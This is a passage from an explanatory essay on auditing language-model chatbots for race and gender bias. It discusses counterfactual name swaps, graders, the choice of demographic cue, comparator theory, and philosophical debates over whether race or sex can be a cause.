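FiSCo would detect the different salary figures but give them no extra weight. The $6,000 gap lowers the score exactly as much as the different final suggestions do, and a gap of $60 or $60,000 would have the same effect. Extra length also counts as a difference. If Thomas's answer had repeated all of Laura's advice and added four more tips, the similarity would have been only 8/12, or 0.67.

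The score also doesn't show who got the better advice, and it barely changes when the odds shift slightly. If each answer's only claim is "accept" or "negotiate", with the probabilities from Laura's original example, the average similarity is 0.52 for two answers to Laura, 0.50 for two answers to Thomas and 0.50 for one answer to each. The average within a name is therefore 0.51, only 0.01 higher than between names, because of the same squared effect that makes flip rates insensitive. For salary advice, extracting the salary figure from every answer and comparing the averages is simpler and shows the direction of the gap.

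### Tone and confidence

Two answers can recommend the same salary with different confidence, and a user who reads "you might perhaps ask for $98,000" may be less likely to ask. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, looked for such differences in career advice. They gave 30 requests to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, each under eight descriptions of the user that varied age, gender and immigrant status. Neither model refused any request, so an audit that compared only refusals would have found no difference between users.

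The researchers then counted words from fixed lists of 18 hedging markers (such as "might" and "perhaps"), 12 polite expressions and 15 discouraging terms. A standard program rated how positive each answer sounded. GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (averages of 0.73 and 0.40, p = 0.012). Llama's answers sounded less positive for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men (p = 0.047).

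These effects are small and uncertain. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every hedging average it reports is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a count per answer. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in 30 answers to the younger men and 12 in 30 answers to the older women. Each model gave only one answer per request and description. The researchers compared 28 pairs of descriptions on four measures in two models, or 224 comparisons, without correcting for multiple comparisons, so chance alone could produce about 11 p-values below 0.05. They present their findings as hypotheses for others to test.

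Word lists can't detect a difference in the advice itself. Neither salary answer contains a hedge, so a count of hedges is the same for both. Word lists can also show differences that aren't real: "may" counts as a hedge even in "ask at your May review", and "risk" counts as discouraging even in "there is little risk in asking". Answer length hardly varied in this study, but the prompts had asked for 120 to 150 words.

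### Equally good answers

Demir and colleagues require answers to have similar conclusions, assumptions and tone, but not identical wording. They measure this similarity with a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, because nobody can write a function that extracts these features from free text in general.

A reward model that responds only to task-relevant content gives equivalent answers equal rewards, but it can also give equal rewards to answers that differ in substance. For example, advice to request $92,000 and advice to request $98,000 could be equally clear and helpful, and receive the same score.

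A reward model can also score identical texts differently. Demir and colleagues scored answers that had no race or gender words to swap under both versions of their prompts. The score was higher with the white version in 69.0% of comparisons and with the male version in 73.8%. To remove this distortion, they score both answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "she" and "he" where necessary.

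They used these scores to train a small model. Ordinary reinforcement learning for helpfulness made the paired answers differ more. Adding a penalty for unequal rewards slowed this but didn't prevent it.

Another of their training methods pushed the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts closer together. The resulting model did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but not in open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a change-management executive, it described general duties such as managing risk for a man, but made gender inclusion a central part of the job for a woman. The average divergence between the next-token distributions was only 0.007, where zero means identical, but small differences at each token can add up to different advice.

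### Errors by the grader

FiSCo and Demir's team both use language models to judge answers, as OpenAI did in its study of stored names. The harm from a grader's mistakes depends on whether those mistakes are related to the name.

Suppose a grader misreads 10% of all answers, turning "accept" into "negotiate" and the reverse. Laura's probability of "accept" then appears to be $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, while Thomas's stays at 0.5. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and detecting it takes about 605 runs under each name instead of 385. Now suppose the name has no effect and both probabilities are 0.5, but the grader misreads 10% of the "negotiate" answers to Laura and none of those to Thomas. Her probability then appears to be 0.55, and doing more runs only makes this false gap look more certain.

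Blind grading guards against the second kind of error. The auditor removes names and pronouns and doesn't tell the grader which user received which answer. If the grader compares answers side by side, the auditor should also vary the order, since Vohra and Ravikiran found that models favoured whichever file came first.

The graders in Demir's study were only partly blind. Each saw one answer and never its counterpart, but knew the person's race or gender, because part of the task was to spot needless comments about it. That knowledge could have introduced the kind of bias the study had found in the reward model. An auditor could have a blind grader record the recommendation and the salary figure, and a second grader, who knows the attribute, look for stereotypes.

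Demir and colleagues took the median score of three graders, one each from Meta, Alibaba (developer of Qwen) and DeepSeek. On prompts where race or gender should not affect the answer, all three gave the same score 81% of the time. But most scores were near the top of the scale, so they would often have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged only 0.26 on these prompts, and was 0.39 on prompts where the attribute should affect the answer.

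Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise in comparisons between models, but an auditor assessing the one answer Laura received has no other answers to average over. Using models from several companies also does not reduce biases that the models share, perhaps from similar training text.

Checking a sample against human judgements can expose shared errors, if the sample is representative. Two people judged each of FiSCo's 383 cases, and a third reviewed disagreements. Xu and colleagues discarded cases that still had no consensus after three rounds. A model may well be least reliable on those cases, so the 80% agreement probably overstates how well the method matches human judgement. The check should also cover each protected attribute separately, because OpenAI's grader agreed with people less well on race than on gender.

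### Verdicts and written feedback

Even a perfect grader has to know which part of an answer to examine. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on a task that required both a verdict and written feedback. Each model read call transcripts and answered yes-or-no questions about the worker, such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. It also wrote coaching feedback, with scores for strengths and areas for improvement.

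The researchers altered 3,000 real transcripts by changing details such as the worker's name, way of speaking or record of past performance. They measured how often the verdict flipped and how far the scores moved in either direction. The flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% depending on the model.

The same cues affected verdicts and feedback differently. Changing a name to suggest a different ethnicity flipped about 6% of verdicts on average. Adding cues in the worker's speech, such as a few words of Spanish, raised this to nearly 10%, but the average shift in the improvement score stayed at about 5.5 points. An auditor who checked only the feedback scores would have concluded that the extra cues made no difference. Notes from earlier coaching sessions moved the improvement score by about 26 points, while information about a worker's past flipped at most 16.4% of verdicts.

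Neither measure subtracts an instability floor, so some of this movement is ordinary variation between runs. Some alterations may also have changed a transcript's substance, which could justify a different verdict. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, checked that each altered transcript kept its meaning, but it could have missed such changes.

In Laura's case, the chatbot could recommend the same salary under both names but sound less confident when it addresses her, or it could recommend a lower figure to her just as confidently. The auditor should therefore test the recommendation, the figure and the tone as separate outcomes, choose them before seeing any answers, and correct for the number of tests. A difference in any of them would not by itself establish that Laura was wronged.

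## What must change for the user to count as having a different race or gender?

So far the auditor has changed Laura's gender by replacing "Laura" with "Thomas" in the chatbot's memory. A name is easy to swap, but a chatbot can also detect a user's sex or race from an explicit statement, their writing style or earlier conversations. The auditor could change any of these, or try to change everything that would plausibly have been different if Laura were a man.

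| What the auditor changes | Example | What else may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| The stored name | "Laura" becomes "Thomas" | The age and social class that the name suggests |
| A stated attribute | The memory says that the user is a man | How prominent the user's sex is |
| Dialect or style | "Maybe I should take it?" becomes "I plan to take it" | Formality, complexity and sometimes meaning |
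| Earlier conversations | A man's chats come before her question | Topics, length and tone |
| Everything that would plausibly differ | A blunter message about a better offer | The facts on which good advice depends |

Many studies test one cue and report the result as an effect of race or gender, which implicitly assumes that all cues for the same group have the same effect. If they did, the auditor could use whichever cue was easiest to use.

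### Four cues for the same group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. They started with 501 requests for advice on health, salaries and law whose correct answers don't depend on race or gender, and expanded them into 14,440 versions. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 had to answer each one with yes or no, or a single dollar figure.

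The researchers signalled that a user was Black or White, male or female, in four ways. They added either a first name from one of three published lists or an explicit race or gender label to the model's memory, or they placed a real person's earlier chatbot conversation before the question. For race only, they also used GPT-5 nano to translate the question into African American Vernacular English. A native speaker checked all 546 building blocks of the translated prompts and corrected two.

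For each question, they measured how much a cue shifted the average answer compared with giving no cue. They then calculated the correlation between the shifts from two cues for the same race. A correlation of 1 would mean that both cues moved the answers in the same pattern across questions.

| Cues for the same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
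| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The choice of name list mattered very little, even though the lists hardly overlapped. The kind of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. The correlation was 0.98 between Black and White users whose race was signalled by the same kind of cue, but only 0.66 between users of the same race signalled by different kinds. Some of the 0.98 correlation probably has nothing to do with race, since adding any name or old conversation to a prompt can shift the answer.

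Conclusions about bias depended on the cue too. Tonneau and colleagues compared outcomes between groups in nine combinations of task and model. At least two cues gave significant results in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations for race and eight for gender. An auditor who used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Results from dialect contradicted the majority in six of the nine combinations, while results from names rarely did. This may be partly because the three name lists nearly always agree with each other and so help form the majority.

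Most of the conflicting gaps were small. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the rate of "yes" answers for Black users ranged from 4% below the rate for White users to 2% above it, depending on the cue. The widest disagreement about pay came from OLMo 2, which recommended 8% less to Black users under the dialect cue and up to 0.6% more under another. On a $90,000 salary, that is $7,200 less or up to $540 more. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between cues. When the researchers reran part of the GPT-5.2 test five times, the averages varied 5 to 18 times less between runs than between cues.

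They recommend testing several cues that real users would produce and reporting each result separately instead of pooling them. This matters most for claims about how a model treats women or Black users in general. An auditor who can see the full input behind Laura's response knows which cues it contained and can test those. If a stored name was the only sign of her sex, a reversal under some other cue has no bearing on her answer.

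### Why the cues disagree

This is partly because some cues signal race much more strongly than others. Tonneau's team showed the models the prompts with Black cues and asked them to guess the user's race. Llama guessed "Black" for 99.4% of the explicit labels, 14.5% of the dialect prompts, 5% to 11% of the names and under 2% of the conversations. GPT-5.2 did better with names, guessing "Black" for 9% to 36% of them, depending on the list. The researchers acknowledge that a model's guess when asked directly is only a rough guide to what influences its advice.

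Cues also change other features of the prompt's language. Earlier conversations raised the reading level of the whole prompt by about five school grades and made it several times longer. The dialect translation lowered the reading level by about two-thirds of a grade. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its dialect gaps were the largest of any model. Wording can therefore change the advice even when the model shows no sign of identifying the user's race.

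To separate the two influences, the researchers used regressions that compared versions of the same question. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and the model's guess about race did so in seven. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black rather than White, while the race that the cue was meant to signal made a difference of only $238. But the evidence for an effect of guessed race weakened when the researchers controlled for five more features of language, including length and politeness. The guess then had a clear effect in only four of the nine combinations, none of them involving GPT-5.2.

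### Writing style associated with women

Style can also matter within standard English. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for help with workplace emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request twice, once with more of the features that earlier research associates with women and once with fewer. These features included hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". They then sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.

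The style associated with women generally produced simpler, less formal text. The effect was clearest in emails and weakest in resignation letters, of which there were only 27. The paper also describes the replies as shorter, but the only significant difference in word count was in GPT-4's emails.

In a separate test, the researchers asked for a sign-off with a common man's or woman's name. The name had almost no effect on the text, so an auditor who swapped only names would have concluded that the models treated everyone alike. But in the salary study by Born and colleagues, names and pronouns were enough to produce large gaps, so an auditor can't rely on one cue to show the effect of another.

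The replies might differ because the model copies the user's style. Van Koevering and Field reject this as a full explanation, because the complexity of the prompts explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, presents that figure as the share of the differences due to copying, but it is the share of all variation among replies, including variation caused by what people were asking for. If the two styles produced replies that differed by 0.4 standard deviations, that difference would account for only about 4% of the total variation, so copying could cause all of the difference and still explain very little of the total. The replies differ whatever the cause, but the 34% figure is weaker evidence against copying than it appears.

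The rewriting may also have changed the request. In the paper's main example, the user tells the model to compose an email in the direct version and suggests composing it together in the other. The reply to the second version begins by offering help and proposing a basic structure, which is a reasonable response to an invitation to collaborate. Three people compared rewritten prompts with the originals and judged that 57 of 60 kept the same request, but they could have accepted a shift this small.

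The problem is worse in an audit of advice. If Laura writes "maybe I should take it", the word "maybe" shows that she is undecided, which is relevant to what the chatbot should say. Deleting the word makes her sound more like the average man in the research, but also more certain.

### From the text to the person

Swapping a name shows how the model responds to a change in text. If replacing "Laura" with "Thomas" lowers the probability of "accept", the model's advice on this message depends on which of those names is on file. That may already be a serious defect, since neither name is a reason to take a job.

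It takes more evidence to show that the model is responding to sex. "Thomas" might have an effect that other men's names don't, as "Greg Baker" did in Young and Matthews's study of pain ratings. The auditor would need to try several names for each sex, and preferably to state the user's sex as well. If all of these move the advice in the same direction, sex is a much more plausible explanation than a quirk of one name. If changing the name makes no detectable difference, the model might still respond to sex when a user reveals it in another way.

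It is even harder to claim that Laura would have received different advice if she had been a man. Even setting aside the philosophical question of whether sex or race can be separated from its correlates, the auditor must first decide how much of her message would have stayed the same.

### Two kinds of comparator

People who test for discrimination have long faced the same decision. They compare the person making a complaint with a comparator, a real or imagined person from another group. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of comparator. A *ceteris paribus* comparator differs from the person making the complaint only in the protected attribute, while a *mutatis mutandis* comparator also differs in whatever the attribute has influenced.

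In their example, a university grants tenure purely on the number of publications. It turns down Clara and Mike, who each have 12, and grants tenure to Vincent, who has 18. Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood reduces the number of publications more for women in academia than for men. If Clara would have had 18 publications as a man, Vincent is her adjusted comparator. Her complaint fails if the comparison is with Mike but succeeds if it is with Vincent.

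Write $x_c$ for the facts about the complainant and $x'$ for those about a candidate comparator of another race or sex. Let $d$ measure how different two sets of facts are, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference the tester will accept. The two requirements are

$$\text{all else equal: } d(x_c, x') \le \epsilon \qquad \text{adjusted: } d(g(x_c, a_c), x') \le \epsilon$$

Here $a_c$ is the complainant's own race or sex, and $g$ changes her facts to what they would have been if her race or sex had not influenced them. For Clara, $g$ changes 12 publications to 18.

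If the match is exact, a comparator who differs only in the attribute isolates its direct effect, and an adjusted comparator captures the total effect. Clara's university looks only at publications, so her sex has no direct effect, and the whole effect comes through her publication record. In Laura's case, the direct effect was a 10-point drop in the probability of "accept" and the total effect was a 25-point drop. The other 15 points come from the better offer and the blunter message she might have had as a man. Those differences may reflect unfairness in her life or at her employer, but the chatbot might be right to respond to them.

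Álvarez and Ruggieri don't argue that the adjusted comparator is always better, and which comparator a court would accept is a legal matter. They acknowledge that $g$ requires a causal model that people can disagree about. For a chatbot, $g$ would have to produce the message Laura would have written as a man, and nobody has equations for that. An auditor could ask another language model to draft the message, but the draft would include that model's own stereotypes about how men write, so the audit would partly measure the drafting model.

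### Counterfactual situation testing

When the facts are numbers in a table, the adjusted comparison is easier to carry out. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe a method for examining one person's case in a dataset of past decisions. For a woman whom a bank has refused a loan, it works as follows:

1. Find the $k$ women whose finances are most like hers. They form the control group.
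2. Use a causal model to work out what her finances would have been had she been a man.
3. Find the $k$ men whose finances are most like that adjusted version. They form the test group.
4. Subtract the men's rejection rate, $p_t$, from the women's, $p_c$.

A positive difference is a possible case of discrimination. Because each group contains several people, the method can attach a confidence interval to the difference. The lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval is

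$$(p_c - p_t) - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c) + p_t(1-p_t)}{k}}$$

and the difference is significant if this limit is above zero. Ordinary situation testing, the older method, skips the second step and looks for men whose finances resemble the woman's actual ones.

Alvarez and Ruggieri simulated a bank with 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Being a woman lowered an applicant's salary and account balance. The bank did not consider sex, and approved a loan if the salary plus five times the balance came to more than $225,000. Even a large adjustment to salary and balance doesn't always change the decision. For example, one woman earned $35,000, while her adjusted male counterpart earned $50,796 and had $13,852 in the bank. His total under the bank's rule was about $120,000, so the bank would have turned him down too.

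With groups of 15, the counterfactual method found 288 possible cases, of which 272 were significant. Ordinary situation testing found 55, of which 44 were significant. The bank's rule ignores sex, so these 55 cases arose only because the men and women were imperfectly matched. In these cases, the men in the test groups earned $96,182 on average and the women in the control groups $94,372. If the goal is to measure the direct effect of sex, all 55 are false alarms. Auditors of a language model avoid this problem by rerunning the same message.

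The gap between the methods depends on the size of the attribute's effect in the causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri also applied an invented admissions rule to real data on US law school applicants, again with groups of 15. For race, the counterfactual method found 256 cases and the ordinary method found 33. For gender, they found 78 and 77. In their causal model, race has a much larger effect than gender on test scores, so adjusting for gender hardly changes the comparison. A different causal model would give different counts for the same applicants and decisions.

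The confidence intervals also describe how the bank treats people like the applicant, not whether her own outcome would have changed. In one of the loan cases, the bank had rejected half of the 16 women in the control group and none of the 16 men in the test group. (This version of the method includes the applicant in the control group and her adjusted counterpart in the test group.) The difference is 0.5, with a lower confidence limit of 0.29, so the method flags the case as significant. But the bank had approved this applicant's loan and would have approved her counterpart's too.

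The interval can also be far too narrow. When the bank has rejected every woman in the control group and no man in the test group, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the groups contain only 32 people. Alvarez and Ruggieri point to other formulas for small samples.

The idea of a neighbourhood is still useful for auditing chatbots. Suppose the auditor tests 20 slight rewordings of Laura's message. If the name shifts the odds on most of them, the finding doesn't depend on her exact wording. But a well-measured result for the message Laura actually sent still stands, even if the results for the neighbouring messages differ.

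### Why a long conversation can't simply be replayed

All these comparisons assume a single message and a single answer. Suppose Laura's chatbot tells her to accept the offer, and she writes back to ask how to word the acceptance. If it had told her to negotiate, she would probably have asked how much more to request. Her second message depends partly on the first answer, so the auditor can't treat it as a fixed input.

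One option is to keep the whole transcript, change only the name and regenerate the last answer. This isolates the name's direct effect on that answer, but it misses any bias in the earlier answers, because they stay unchanged. For example, if the earlier answers had steered only Laura towards accepting, the chatbot might still help both users write the same polite acceptance, and the audit would find no bias.

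If the auditor regenerates every answer but keeps Laura's messages, her messages may not fit the new answers. If the first answer changes to "negotiate", for example, her next message still asks for help with an acceptance that the model didn't recommend. The model then has to respond to a conversation that no user would have had. The auditor could have another language model write new replies as Laura, but this adds assumptions about what she would have written, which nobody can check.

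With a stored generator state, the auditor can replay the conversation up to the first answer that changes. As long as each replayed answer matches the original word for word, Laura would have seen the same text, so the auditor can reuse her next message. When an answer differs, the auditor knows that the name changed it, but not how the conversation would have continued. Suppose each answer has a one in six chance of changing, like the first. The chance that five answers in a row stay the same is then $(5/6)^5$, or about 40%. It would be lower in practice, because long answers can differ in wording even when the advice is the same.

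Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding multi-turn discussions from their study. They placed a finished conversation before a new question and recorded one answer. The conversations came from other people, so the test shows how the model answers when it is given another user's history, but not what Laura's own history would have contained if she had been a man.

### Testing real accounts

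Auditors can test the effect of a real user's whole history by switching it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports such a test, which Princeton researchers ran in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states, who installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

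The repetitions show how much each user's answers vary by chance. Two language models rated the political slant of every answer on a seven-point scale from pro-Democratic to pro-Republican, without knowing which answers had used memory. The researchers took the average gap between answers with and without memory, and subtracted the average gap between answers given under the same setting. Suppose one user's answers score 1 and 0 with memory, and 0 and 0 without it. The gap between settings averages 0.5, and so does the gap within them, so there is no sign that memory had an effect.

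Across all users, the gap between settings was 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the scale) larger than the gap within them. Memory also moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Outright endorsements appeared in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls these analyses preliminary and warns that the numbers may change.

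The audit turns memory on and off but doesn't vary a protected attribute, so it can't show that ChatGPT treats women and men differently, or which remembered detail changed an answer. The researchers never told ChatGPT anyone's political party, though it may have inferred this from past chats. Turning memory off also doesn't make a user anonymous, because the chatbot can often still see their full name and approximate location.

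An auditor could adapt the design to sex by asking Laura's question twice with "Laura" in the chatbot's memory and twice with "Thomas", leaving the rest of her account unchanged. But if Laura had once asked about maternity leave, that chat would now be in Thomas's history and make him an implausible user. Removing the chat would make him more believable, but any change in the advice could then be due to the missing chat rather than the name.

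## Are counterfactuals about race and gender well defined, and do they capture discrimination?

Suppose Laura's message mentions that her husband wants her to take the job. If the auditor changes only the stored name, the user appears to be a man with a husband. If the auditor also changes "husband" to "wife", the user appears to be a man in an opposite-sex marriage, like Laura's, but the auditor has now altered her message. The auditor could describe either test as changing only the user's sex.

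Several philosophers and legal scholars think such puzzles come from a mistake about what race and sex are. They object to a definition of discrimination common in law and social science. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, quotes a version from the US National Research Council, which told researchers to ask what would have happened to a nonwhite person "if he or she had been white". If that question has no definite meaning, or if its answer doesn't show whether anyone was wronged, individual-level audits have the same problem.

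### Can an attribute be a cause?

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that something can be a cause only if the same unit, such as a person, could have gone without it. For example, a patient who took a drug could have not taken it. Race and sex are attributes, and Kohler-Hausmann quotes Holland's view that a unit whose attribute changes will "no longer be the same unit". On this view, someone who says that race caused an outcome is only describing a statistical pattern across different people.

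The practical impossibility of changing someone's race is a weak reason to think that counterfactuals about race are ill defined. As Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but everyone understands what that experiment would involve. Weinberger thinks the important question is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, and that it matters little whether someone of another race would still be the same person. If changing race meant changing everything else, nobody could tell whether race caused an outcome or was merely evidence of it.

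Some changes of race that we can imagine are also the wrong ones for judging discrimination. Weinberger mentions a fictional experiment that alters a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. A candidate whom an employer rejected last week isn't asking what would have happened after such a change, because if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, she might never have applied for the job.

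In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed avoiding the difficulty by treating the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. An experimenter can change what an employer believes about a candidate by changing a name, without changing the candidate. This suits Laura's case well because her name enters the model's input at a definite point, and the auditor can replace it without assuming anything about what a male Laura would be like.

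Weinberger finds the proposal too narrow as a general account. It ties discrimination to the moment when a particular decision-maker first perceives someone's race, but a gap in callbacks is evidence of discrimination however many people sat on the hiring committee. Perception also can't replace race everywhere in a causal model. If earlier discrimination kept a candidate from gaining qualifications, the current employer's perception of the candidate's race didn't cause that.

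Mistaken perceptions are a harder case. Suppose Laura's brother borrows her account and gets the advice that goes with her name. If perception is the cause, he has the same complaint as Laura. Weinberger considers a view on which discrimination requires an accurate perception, so that a white candidate is not a victim of racial discrimination if an employer rejects him after mistaking him for Black. Weinberger admits that this consequence may be controversial. It also seems unhelpful in an audit, because the service would have treated the brother differently for the same reason as Laura and would need the same repair.

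### Can the category change while its features stay fixed?

A more serious objection concerns the features that an auditor holds fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann set it out in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), using the Berkeley admissions figures from the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of men who applied for graduate study and 35% of women, but the gap disappeared within departments. Let $S$ be sex, $D$ the choice of department and $A$ admission. The usual causal model has two equations:

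$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D)$$

To find the direct effect of sex, a researcher changes $S$ in the second equation and holds $D$ fixed. This assumes modularity, meaning that each equation describes a separate mechanism that could change while the other stayed the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex and choice of department are separate in this way. Mathematics counts as a male subject in our society, and they regard such associations as part of what sex is as a social status. On this view the relation is constitutive, meaning that one thing helps make up another. A rock that breaks a window is a cause, because the rock and the window exist independently and one event follows the other. Hydrogen, by contrast, is part of a water molecule, not a cause of it. Removing one hydrogen from the molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, and we can't learn from its behaviour how water would behave without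 hydrogen.

Their main analogy is Catholicism. Suppose a researcher models being Catholic as one variable and attending Sunday Mass as another, with an arrow between them. If the two are modular, every Catholic could start attending Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what being Catholic means or any of its other effects. That is hard to believe, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

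Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that a researcher can tell a decision-maker that a particular candidate is Catholic but doesn't go to Mass, and can record what happens. But they deny that the result is the effect of Catholicism apart from going to Mass. Similarly, an auditor can put the name "Thomas" on an account that mentions maternity leave and get an answer, but they would object to calling the difference in answers the effect of sex alone.

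Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They consider the views that race is biological, that it doesn't exist, and that societies construct it through history and power. Someone who thinks races don't exist can't ask what would have happened if Nora, the Latina loan applicant in their example, had been of a different race. If societies construct race, they argue, it probably can't vary separately from the injustices that give it meaning. That leaves the biological view, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

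The argument for eliminating race is too quick. Someone who doubts that races exist can still study how people behave when they believe in them, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say themselves in a later paper. If a bank refuses Nora a loan because it believes a false theory of race, the refusal is still a real effect of that belief.

Kasirzadeh and Smart have a better argument about similarity. In the theory of David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most like ours where its condition is met. A standard problem case, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust," seems true, but a world that survived because the button failed would look far more like ours than one in ruins. Judging by overall resemblance therefore gives the wrong result, so someone has to decide which resemblances count. In Laura's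 case, someone has to decide whether a man with a husband or a man with a wife is the closer match. An auditor can make the comparison precise by listing every word that stays fixed, but may still have chosen the wrong comparison.

### Components, signals and levels of description

In three replies, researchers accept that race is a social construct but try to keep the causal question. In 2016 Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks". An experimenter can change one stick, such as a name or a dialect, even though nobody can change the whole bundle.

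According to Weinberger, this doesn't explain why experimenters choose the names they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan first surveyed people about which race they associated with each name. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately common among Black Americans but which respondents didn't identify as Black. Such names could belong to the bundle as much as any other, but they were useless for the experiment because they didn't convey race to the reader.

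Weinberger therefore treats a name as a signal of race instead of a part of it. Let $C$ be the category, $S$ the signal and $Y$ the outcome, so that $C \to S \to Y$. The experimenter leaves $C$ unchanged and sets $S$ to the value it would have had if $C$ had been different. Unlike an ordinary randomised intervention, this one depends on what normally determines $S$, since the new name must be one that a person of the other race would plausibly have.

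Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting to show that a social construct can be distinct from its signals. Originals cost more than near-perfect forgeries only because of how societies value art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer, which changes the signal while the painting remains authentic. Researchers can also remove a signal. One study compared the drivers whom police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, when officers could less easily see a driver's race. An auditor can similarly delete the stored name.

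Weinberger accepts that the method fails when the signals have no clear limit. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't establish that Clinton's sex hadn't hurt her, because people interpret a smile differently on a man. A fair test might need the male actor to smile less, and to change any other gesture that audiences interpret differently depending on gender. Once the list of changes is open-ended, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man is hardly different from asking how society treats male politicians. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés are a much closer comparison than this debate for a short message with one stored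 name, but not for a year of stored conversations.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue that Weinberger concedes too much. To avoid the modularity problem, Weinberger would have to count schools, neighbourhoods and social position as signals. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, the thin view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

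Mossé and colleagues reply that race and its components belong in separate causal models, at different levels of detail. They illustrate this with a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because the object is red. Nobody can change the colour from red to blue and keep the shade crimson, but this is no reason to doubt that colour affects pecking. A rule they call an alignment links the two levels by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

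The alignment has to be causally consistent, meaning that changing the shade and then translating the result into the simpler model must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. If the bird pecked at scarlet but ignored crimson, "red" would be a poor description of what made it peck.

Race would be the higher-level variable, with names, ancestry, education and social position below it. A résumé experiment then relies on the equation

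$$P(Y \mid do(R_1)) - P(Y \mid do(R_2)) = P(Y \mid do(r_1)) - P(Y \mid do(r_2))$$

where $Y$ is a callback, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two races, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are résumés that differ only in the name. The left side is what the researchers want to know, and the right side is what they measure. The two can differ if some ways of changing race have different effects from others. Mossé and colleagues note that replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, might affect callbacks differently from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal".

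This lets an auditor check part of a philosophical dispute. If three ways of making Laura's account look like a man's change the probability of "accept" by −10, −9 and −11 percentage points, it is reasonable to say that being a man lowers it by about 10 points. If the changes are −10, −12 and +10, the average is −4, which isn't close to any of them. The disagreement that Tonneau's team found between cues looks more like the second pattern, although some of it came from length and reading level, which are not components of race.

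The comparison has to be morally relevant as well as consistent. Mossé and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a man and a woman attend job interviews with identical résumés and answers, both wearing skirts. The woman follows the usual norms of dress and the man breaks them, so the experiment is useful for finding out whether employers penalise men who wear skirts, but not how they treat typical male applicants.

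US Supreme Court justices faced such a choice in 2020, in the case of a gay man whose employer had fired him. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom it would have fired. They disagreed about what should stay the same, as two auditors might about the husband in Laura's message. Each side could use the abstraction model to state its assumptions exactly, but Mossé and colleagues don't claim that it shows which side is right.

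### What does a decision-maker perceive?

Greiner and Rubin's proposal seemed to avoid these problems by changing only a perception. Mossé and colleagues reply that the same problem arises for perceptions, because perceptions of race are tied to perceptions of names, schools and so on. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) develops this point with a story about witches.

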